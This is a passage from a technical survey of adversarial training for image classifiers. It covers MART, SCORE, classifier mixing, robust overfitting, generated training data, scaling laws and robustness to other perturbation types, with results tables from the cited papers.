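If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, the penalty has a tenth of its full weight; if the probability is 0.2, it has four fifths. Training therefore puts more weight on stabilising predictions for images where this probability is low, and uses the label to move those predictions towards the right class.

MART does very well against PGD, as Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show:

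| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 58.47% | 50.89% |

Under AutoAttack, MART's lead over PGD training disappears on both networks, and its clean accuracy is about 5 points lower. MART did better on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, where it made the wider network about 1 point more robust than PGD training or TRADES did. MART's RobustBench entry has 87.50% clean accuracy and 56.29% accuracy under AutoAttack, but that network was trained on extra images.

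### Changing the target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that PGD training gives the network the wrong target. Suppose a photograph is ambiguous, so that the true probability of "cat" is 0.9. After a small change, the true probability might be 0.7. PGD training asks the network to match the original probabilities everywhere in the ball, so a network that correctly outputs 0.7 at the changed image receives a penalty of 0.12. If p*(x) stands for the true class probabilities at x, the quantity that PGD training lowers is

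E [ max_(x′) KL( p*(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

Under this definition, a network that gave the true probabilities at every point would not have the lowest possible robust error. Pang and colleagues propose comparing the network with the true probabilities at the changed image instead:

E [ max_(x′) KL( p*(x′) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

The self-consistent robust error (SCORE) is zero for a network that always gives the true probabilities, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict under this measure. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, training on the usual robust error produced a curve that was too smooth, while training on SCORE produced one close to the true curve.

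A real dataset gives only a label for each original image, so nobody can compute SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality. If C is the average of the largest distance between p*(x) and p*(x′) in each ball, then

| usual error − C | ≤ SCORE ≤ usual error + C

C depends only on the data. When the usual error is large, lowering it also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. But if C is 0.12 and training reduces the usual error to 0.05, SCORE must be at least 0.07, because the network is smoother than the truth. Pang and colleagues suggest this as one reason long adversarial training can make a network worse on new images.

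Plain distances trained poorly in practice, so they used the squared difference between the probabilities, for which they proved a similar bound. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a cap on the squared error, they obtained these averages over five runs:

| Training | Measure of difference | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | KL divergence | 82.46% | 48.39% |
| PGD | Squared error | 82.80% | 49.63% |
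| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47% | 49.14% |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.75% | 49.57% |

Switching to squared error requires no extra computation and improves both clean and robust accuracy. The gains are weaker evidence for the theory, since SCORE requires a target that changes within the ball and neither method used one. PGD training still compared the network's prediction for every attacked image with the original label, and the TRADES penalty compared it with the prediction for the clean image. Squared error might help for another reason, such as limiting the influence of images that the network gets badly wrong.

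Pang and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES, squared error and a million synthetic images. Lowering β from 6 to 3 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 88.60% and left AutoAttack accuracy at about 61%. The best β depends on the size of the network and the amount of data. RobustBench lists a 2021 model with the same architecture and as many synthetic images at 87.33% clean and 60.73% AutoAttack accuracy, so squared error and the lower β together gained about 1.3 points of clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when training data is limited.

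### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

A developer can also leave training alone and combine two finished networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, average the probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, with a weight α on the robust one:

p_mixed(x) = (1 − α) · p_ordinary(x) + α · p_robust(x)

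This works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. On a clean image, the robust network might give the true class 0.35 and a wrong class 0.45, while the ordinary network gives them 0.98 and 0.01. With α = 0.75, the mixture gives them 0.51 and 0.34, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake. If an attack makes the ordinary network give the wrong class a probability of 1, while the robust network gives the true class 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, the same mixture gives them 0.45 and 0.40 and still classifies the image correctly.

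The ordinary network can shift the mixture's probability difference between two classes by at most 1 − α in the wrong direction. The mixture is therefore guaranteed to withstand the attack if the robust network's lead for the true class stays at or above (1 − α)/α throughout the ball. With α = 0.75, the required lead is one third. With α = 0.5 it is 1, which means complete confidence, and below 0.5 there is no guarantee. Bai and colleagues mix probabilities instead of logits because a fooled network's logits can be arbitrarily large, so its influence would have no such limit.

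Bai and colleagues' full method, adaptive smoothing, chooses α separately for each image. A small mixing network, adapted from a detector of adversarial examples, raises α when an image looks attacked. An attacker can also target this network, since fooling it puts more weight on the fragile classifier. They therefore added a component to AutoAttack that tries to lower α, and trained the mixing network against strong attacks. They found it robust to the kinds of attack it was trained on, but so were earlier detectors, and attackers got past those with other methods.

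MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, has no mixing network and instead applies a nonlinear transformation to the networks' outputs before mixing them. RobustBench lists both methods for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The robust network in each row below is a WideResNet-70-16 that had 50 million synthetic images in training:

| Model | Additional networks | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | None | 93.25% | 70.69% |
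| Adaptive smoothing | ResNet-152 and mixing network | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | ResNet-152 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

Both mixtures gain about 2 points of clean accuracy. Adaptive smoothing loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy, while MixedNUTS loses 1.0, even against an attack adapted to it. The gain in clean accuracy can be larger on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, Bai and colleagues reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, and no model on RobustBench at the time came within about ten points of that clean accuracy. Part of the gain may come from extra data, since the ordinary network can be pre-trained on a much larger dataset.

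With a fixed α, a developer can change the balance after training, whereas changing β in TRADES requires training a new network. But every prediction requires running both large networks, plus the mixing network in adaptive smoothing. Loading them all also uses more memory.

### Two attempts from 2026

In *Robust Alignment* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues modify PGD training by using the weaker perturbation described above for images near the decision boundary and adding a new penalty. To compute the penalty, they make two random variants of each training image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and attack both. They then blend the two attacked images and penalise the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked variants. This lets the network change its probabilities gradually as an image changes, as long as the label stays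 the same.

The method was compared with PGD training, TRADES, MART and Cons-AT, an earlier method that asks for matching predictions on two attacked variants. All the comparisons included AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method reached 83.69% clean and 47.94% robust accuracy. Both figures are about 1 point better than PGD training, but only 0.3 and 0.2 points better than Cons-AT, a difference within the variation between runs. Adding the same changes to ReBAT, a stronger 2023 method, gave small but real improvements without extra training data. Clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%.

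Hou and Liu's method, from September 2026, is meant to serve several values of ε with one network. They first trained five networks at ε between 0 and 8/255, and found that each did best, or nearly so, at the ε it had trained on. Their Threat Conditional Network takes ε as a second input. A small added network turns ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's features:

new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) · features + B(ε)

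During training, ε is drawn at random for each example, with zero chosen more often than the other values. The added parts increase the number of weights by 4.6% and barely change the amount of computation.

The main results use PGD-20 attacks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new network, which takes ε as an input, has 93.85% clean accuracy and 45.16% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for ordinary PGD training at 8/255. But the new network's two figures come from different settings, with the input set to 0 for clean images and 8/255 for attacked ones. In use, there is no label showing whether an image has been attacked. With the input fixed at 8/255, the network's clean accuracy is 87.44%, still 3.4 points above PGD training.

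AutoAttack removes the advantage in robustness at the largest ε. These are the results for ResNet-18, with the correct ε as the input to the new network:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, separate network for each ε | 95.09% | 83.65% | 75.03% | 56.07% | 31.29% |
| PGD at 8/255 only | 84.07% | 74.32% | 68.10% | 56.97% | 31.29% |
| Threat Conditional Network | 93.85% | 84.25% | 73.92% | 54.66% | 25.28% |

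At 8/255, Hou and Liu's network is 6 points less robust than the best specialised one here and 13 points less robust on WideResNet-28-10, although they write that it matches or beats the best specialised one at every ε and under every attack. Their baseline is also weak, since Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-18 keeps 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The method seems useful for small perturbations of known size, where one network comes close to several specialised ones. Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown ε to future work.

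## Overfitting, training data and model size

TRADES, MART and related methods change the training loss, but larger robustness gains on CIFAR-10 have come from stopping training earlier, adding images and enlarging the network. Yang and colleagues showed that a PGD-trained network can be far more robust on its training images than on new ones.

### Why robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple task in which learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d features drawn from a Gaussian with mean yθ and standard deviation σ. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in magnitude. The noise σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

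A learner that has seen only one example (x, y) can use w = yx as its weights and classify a new example x′ by the sign of w·x′. Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. Each weight contains noise about five times as large as the signal, but this noise is unrelated to the noise in x′, so most of it cancels over 10,000 features. For class +1, w·x′ averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

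An attacker who can shift each feature by ε lowers that score by ε · Σ|w_i|. The noise doesn't cancel, because the attacker chooses each shift based on the sign of its weight. The weights average about 4.07 in size, so an ε of 0.25 lowers the score by about 10,170, and accuracy falls to about 47%. If the learner knew θ and used it as the weights, the same attack would lower the score by only 2,500 and almost never succeed. A robust classifier therefore exists, but the learner needs more than one example to find it.

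Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. With four examples, the attack lowers the score by about 5,380, and accuracy under attack rises above 99.9%. More generally, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust classifier, for any ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. A task with a hundred times as many features therefore needs about ten times as many examples, but one example is still enough for high clean accuracy.

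With fewer than about ε²√d / log d training examples, every algorithm does little better than guessing under attack. The examples give an estimate z of the mean of class +1, and −z for class −1. If every entry of z is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract z from examples of class +1 and add it to examples of class −1. The two classes then can't be told apart from the training data. Enough data removes this limit, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

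The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every feature is either +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of these values undoes any shift smaller than 1. One example is then enough for both accuracy and robustness. MNIST is close to this case, which is consistent with the thresholds that Mądry and colleagues found in their robust network. When Schmidt and colleagues added a fixed thresholding layer to their networks, far fewer MNIST images were needed for robustness, but the layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

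The formula assumes that the data come from two Gaussian distributions, so it can't give the number of images that CIFAR-10 would need. But the pattern also appears in real data such as SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy on SVHN levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, since accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training for too long lowers robust accuracy on test images. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, reducing the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under 10-step PGD reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then dropped to 48.6%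 by the end of training, although the robust loss on training images kept falling.

They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. These are the accuracies under PGD on test images:

| Dataset | ε | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

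Clean accuracy usually keeps rising while robust accuracy declines, so the decline shows up only in tests under attack. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting also happens in training with multi-step attacks.

Early stopping helps here too. Rice and colleagues saved copies of an 18-layer network during training and kept the one that was most accurate under attack on 1,000 held-out images. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the copy that did best on that set.

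Early stopping also changed the comparison between PGD training and newer methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20. With the same architecture and attack, PGD training reached 57.7% when Rice and colleagues kept the best checkpoint. The TRADES result had also relied on an early checkpoint. In their reproduction, TRADES fell from 55.9% robust accuracy at its best to 49.4% at the end of training. Earlier comparisons had therefore compared the best checkpoint of one method with the final checkpoint of another. Rice and colleagues concluded that PGD training with early stopping could match almost all the recent improvements on it.

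That conclusion was a little too strong. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) applied early stopping to both methods and used stronger attacks. TRADES reached 51.91% accuracy under these attacks and PGD training reached 50.80%, varying by about 0.2 points between runs. TRADES also led by about one point when they added extra images, similar to the lead Wang and colleagues later measured.

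Rice and colleagues also tried the usual ways of reducing overfitting. Reducing the learning rate more gradually made the decline smoother but lowered the best robust accuracy. Penalties on large weights either failed to prevent the decline or restricted the network too much. Smaller networks didn't help either, since networks of every size lost robustness late in training and larger ones were generally more robust. Only additional unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping, raising the best robust accuracy of the 18-layer network to 59.8%.

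### Unlabelled images

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used the Gaussian task to show that extra images help even without human labels. A few labelled examples are enough to train an accurate classifier, which can then label many more. Some of these labels will be wrong, but the errors mostly weaken the signal without changing its direction. If 90% of the labels are right, averaging yx over the new examples gives roughly 0.8θ plus noise, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Multiplying all of a classifier's weights by 0.8 doesn't change its predictions, so the final classifier can be nearly as robust as one trained on correct labels.

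Their method for neural networks, robust self-training, follows the same plan. They first trained an ordinary network on the labelled images and used it to label the unlabelled ones. They then trained a second network on both sets with a robust loss, for which they used TRADES.

For CIFAR-10, they took the additional images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't fit any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a classifier with an eleventh class for those images. They then selected the 50,000 highest-scoring images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that were close to test images.

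With these 500,000 images, a WideResNet-28-10 kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Ordinary training on the same images gave no robustness, so the images help only in combination with adversarial training. SVHN's 531,000 extra images have labels, which makes it possible to measure how much the labels matter. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), a concurrent study, likewise found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the benefit of labelled ones.

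More images don't always help. Carmon and colleagues got about half of the improvement from the first 100,000 images. Gowal and colleagues repeated the selection with a different classifier and reached 57.29% robust accuracy with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. A larger selection has to include images with lower scores, which are less likely to belong to any of the ten classes.

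### Averaging the weights

Gowal and colleagues trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which details of the recipe matter. One useful addition was weight averaging, which keeps a second set of weights θ′ and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.995, about half of the average comes from the last 140 updates. Training continues with the weights θ, while the developer tests and uses their average, θ′. The averaged network behaves somewhat like a group of networks from different moments in training, but takes no longer to run than a single network. Averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points without extra images and by 0.7 points with them.

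Weight averaging doesn't prevent robust overfitting, because later weights gradually replace the better, earlier ones in the average. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) reasoned that averaging should help most when successive versions of the network are equally good. They therefore combined it with augmentation, which alters the training images at random so that the network rarely trains on the same one twice. Earlier studies, including Rice and colleagues', had found that stronger augmentation gave no advantage over early stopping.

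Data augmentation improved robust accuracy when combined with weight averaging, though it had not done so alone. Without averaging, MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, reached a lower peak robust accuracy than ordinary cropping in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues. But its robust accuracy didn't decline late in training, so the averaged network kept improving and ended up ahead. CutMix, which replaces part of one image with part of another, did better still, reaching 60.07% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside images, about 3 points above the previous best. According to *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), CutMix prevents robust overfitting, while Cutout, which blanks out part of the image, does not.

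### Images from generative models

An augmented image still resembles the one it came from. Rebuffi and colleagues searched the training and test sets for the closest match to each augmented image and usually found it in the training set. For the extra Tiny Images, the closest match was about as likely to be a test image as a training image. This may explain why the extra images still helped more than CutMix.

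A generative model can add variety to the training data without any outside photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. Adding its images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, or 64.20% when combined with CutMix. The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 training images, so the gain must come from presenting the same information in a form the classifier could use better.

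*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used a newer diffusion model to generate training images and varied their number. Robust overfitting was severe without generated images and became milder as their number grew from 100,000 to a million. With enough generated images, longer training could help the network instead of harming it. This approach reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack with 50 million generated images.

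### Progress on CIFAR-10

These models from RobustBench show how far the changes have raised robust accuracy at 8/255. The number in the network column is the approximate number of weights:

| Model | Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | WideResNet-34-10, 46 million | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-34-20, 186 million | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
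| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10, 36 million | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million | 500,000 photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16, 365 million | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

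Size explains only a small part of the 9.4-point improvement from the first row to the second, although the second network is four times as large. Gowal and colleagues reached 50.80% with early-stopped PGD training on a WideResNet-28-10, which is smaller than either network. Size mattered more between the third and fourth rows. When Gowal and colleagues used their improved recipe on Carmon and colleagues' architecture, robust accuracy was 62.76%, about halfway between the two rows.

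In April 2026, 73.71% was still the highest reliable result on the leaderboard, almost two years after its publication. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, raised the same model's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack adapted to the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's accuracy.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

The steady gains suggest that larger networks and more images might eventually solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) by fitting formulas to the results of many training runs and extrapolating. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images.

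They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). It compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. One of their formulas for the loss is

L = A / N^α + B · (1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E · (1 + FID)^ε

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters except FID are constants fitted to the results. (Here ε is one of those constants, not the size of the attack.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third doesn't depend on either, so no amount of scaling removes it. Better images reduce it, but only to E.

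The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between N and D. With high-quality images, both should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and trained on about 11 times as many images. By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher.

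The record model used more computation. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one real image for every seven generated ones. A different network reached 71.7% after training only on generated images, so high robustness doesn't require training directly on real photographs, although the image generator was itself trained on them.

According to the formula, robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The record model took about 1.4 × 10²¹, so the prediction extends the trend to roughly 700 million times as much computation. Small errors in the fitted constants could move the limit considerably, and a better architecture or training method would follow a different curve. It is more certain that current methods improve very slowly with scale, which is why Bartoldson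 and colleagues argue for more efficient algorithms.

### Attacked images that people misclassify

Attacks that change what an image appears to show could explain a limit below 100% on robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, the record model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including those it already misclassified without an attack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images, then the originals, and stated their confidence each time.

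On average, the three participants correctly classified about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they had also classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the limit that the scaling law predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three participants were researchers on the project and nobody tested them on the 7,371 images. AutoAttack also altered the images to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

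The attack also causes only part of the human error of nearly 10%. Average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, which means that people also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

To estimate how many attacked images no longer fit their labels, Bartoldson and colleagues added GPT-4 as a fourth participant. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, often because the image now clearly seemed to show an object of another class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognise.

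This challenges the assumption that no change within the usual radius of 8/255 alters an image's true label. An attacked image can look like a horse without being close to any horse in the dataset, so the distances Yang and colleagues measured between classes give the assumption less support than they seemed to. Without the invalid images, the record model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, still about 17 points below the estimate for people, which rises to 96.46%.

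### Larger images and larger models

Bartoldson and colleagues studied only WideResNets on CIFAR-10, leaving open whether the same scaling holds for other architectures or for ImageNet. Some of the same difficulties also appear on ImageNet. When Rice and colleagues continued to train ImageNet networks, the networks lost more than half of their robust accuracy to overfitting. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes to ImageNet photographs can mislead people, especially if the attack used a robust network to choose the changes.

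The computation required is a further obstacle for models that process both images and text. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a language model with 7 billion weights in 2023 took about 4 × 10²² operations without any adversarial training, less than 30 times the computation used for their record classifier for ten classes of tiny images. They cite several studies from 2023 that questioned whether making such general-purpose models robust would be practical, or even possible.

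## Perturbations the training did not include

The min-max objective covers only the set S of changes the developer chose, which for most of the networks above was an ℓ∞ ball of one radius. It doesn't penalise errors on images that are rotated, blurred or perturbed beyond that radius. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture changes that leave an image looking the same, and they suggested broader measures of visual similarity for future work.

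### A slightly larger radius

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at different values of ε. Accuracy was the same or higher at values below the training ε, but the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just above it. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the released MNIST network and recorded the smallest change that caused an error on each image. The network's accuracy was 88% at its training value, ε = 0.3 of the pixel range, but only 50% at about 0.34.

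The choice of ε can therefore decide which defence looks best. The black-and-white version of Schott and colleagues' own model, which learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that fits best, had 77% accuracy at an ε of 0.3. But its accuracy didn't fall to 50% until 0.44, so a test at 0.35 would have put it well ahead.

The thresholds in the MNIST network's first layer probably explain the sudden drop. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that these thresholds are about 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker who can raise a black pixel by 0.3 barely reaches the lower threshold, while one who can raise it by 0.35 crosses it.

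### Other norms, rotations and blur

Norms other than ℓ∞ measure the size of a perturbation differently. These are common limits for CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Norm | What it measures | Usual limit | A change at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any value | 8/255 | All 3,072 values change by 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance | 0.5 | One value changes by half its range |
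| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of all changes | 12 | Twelve values change by their full range |

Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of 96, far above the other two limits. Changing twelve values by their full range is far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Training on perturbations from one ball therefore leaves out many of those in the others.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) reports that an 18-layer network trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 59.8% under ℓ2 attacks, but only 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks. Training on ℓ2 attacks gives more balanced results. An ℓ2-trained network in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) had 61.6% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, 46.6% under ℓ1 and 28.3% under ℓ∞.

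Training on ℓ∞ attacks protects even less against rotations. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. Their ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network had 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 but about 9% under this attack, little better than the 5.9% of an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts instead had about 83% accuracy against them and 0% against ℓ∞ attacks.

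Corruptions such as blur raise the same problem, even though no attacker causes them. Tramèr and Boneh cite two studies in which no classifier did best on every corruption.

### The MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks

Mądry and colleagues also reported that their MNIST network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, kept quite good accuracy under PGD with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 4.5. They thought perturbations that large might confuse a person too.

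Schott and colleagues tested the same network with a wider range of attacks. With an ℓ2 version of PGD, the median change needed to fool it was 4.8, close to the original claim. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the class the network outputs and no gradients, needed a median change of 1.4. All their ℓ2 attacks together lowered accuracy to 35% when the change was limited to 1.5. An ordinary network's median was 1.1, so ℓ∞ training had added very little ℓ2 robustness.

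The robust network did worse than the ordinary one against attacks that could change only a limited number of pixels. Changing four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

Tramèr and Boneh saw the same pattern in MNIST networks they had trained themselves, with an ℓ2 limit of 2:

| Training | PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
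|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |

Under the full set of attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network scores 60 points lower on ℓ2 changes than the network trained on them, though it looks more robust under PGD alone.

The thresholds also leave PGD without a gradient to follow. A simplified filter with a threshold of 0.3 outputs max(0, x − 0.3) for a pixel value x. Its output is zero for every x below 0.3, so its slope at x = 0 is zero. Most MNIST pixels are black, and the strongest filters have zero slope at those pixels.

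An ℓ∞ attacker limited to 0.3 can't push a black pixel past the threshold, so it loses nothing from the missing gradient. But an ℓ2 attacker with a limit of 2 can raise 25 black pixels to 0.4, since 0.4 × √25 = 2. This switches on inactive filters and can change the answer. The gradient at the original image doesn't show which 25 pixels to raise, but an attack that only tries changes and checks the answers can find them.

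Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss around two images and found sudden jumps. This is gradient masking, but it affects only ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The network's ℓ∞ robustness is real, and they object to calling its weakness to other perturbations "overfitting", since the network does exactly what it was trained to do.

### Training on several kinds of change

A developer can add other changes to the objective by running a separate attack for each kind. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to combine the results. If S_1, …, S_n are the allowed sets, the worst-case loss for an image is

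max_i max_(δ∈S_i) L(θ, x + δ, y)

and the average loss is

(1/n) · Σ_i max_(δ∈S_i) L(θ, x + δ, y)

If the three attacks on an image reach losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.6, worst-case training uses only the third, while average training weights all three equally. Worst-case training is designed to directly improve the usual measure, union accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every kind of attack.

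Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. They used the task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, and many weak features that a small ℓ∞ change can shift towards the wrong class. An ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can instead use the whole limit to reverse the strong feature.

With the 10,000 weak features of the earlier example, a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and 0% under the ℓ1 attack. If a classifier instead adds up the weak features, their sum averages 300 for class +1, so an ℓ1 change of 2 barely affects it, but the ℓ∞ attack reduces accuracy to 0.13%.

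No classifier can be robust to both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be an example of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack or an example of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier has to give both the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong. Its average accuracy under the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could reach by always giving the same answer.

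A similar argument applies to rotations. If the features form a grid, a small rotation or shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can avoid this by ignoring the places where the strong feature might end up, but then it depends on weak features that an ℓ∞ attack can reverse.

### The measured price

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their task is much simpler than real data, so they also measured the conflict on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained one network for each kind of change and compared these specialists with a network trained on the worst case. Without any conflict, the combined network could match the weakest specialist's accuracy under its own attack, which is the target in this table. The last column gives its accuracy when the attacker may also mix two kinds of change, using part of the limit for each:

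| Dataset and changes | Target | Union accuracy | Mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | – |

The drop in accuracy is 5 to 8 points in the first three cases and 19 in the last. Both CIFAR-10 networks had 100% accuracy on their training images, so the conflict appeared only on new images. It may therefore result partly from a shortage of data, like the loss of clean accuracy, rather than from a limit like the one in the invented task.

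In training against three norms on MNIST, gradient masking reduces robustness further. The combined network again learned thresholds, which lowered the loss PGD could reach in training but left the network less robust than that loss suggested. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. PGD training can produce gradient masking by itself, which researchers had not expected.

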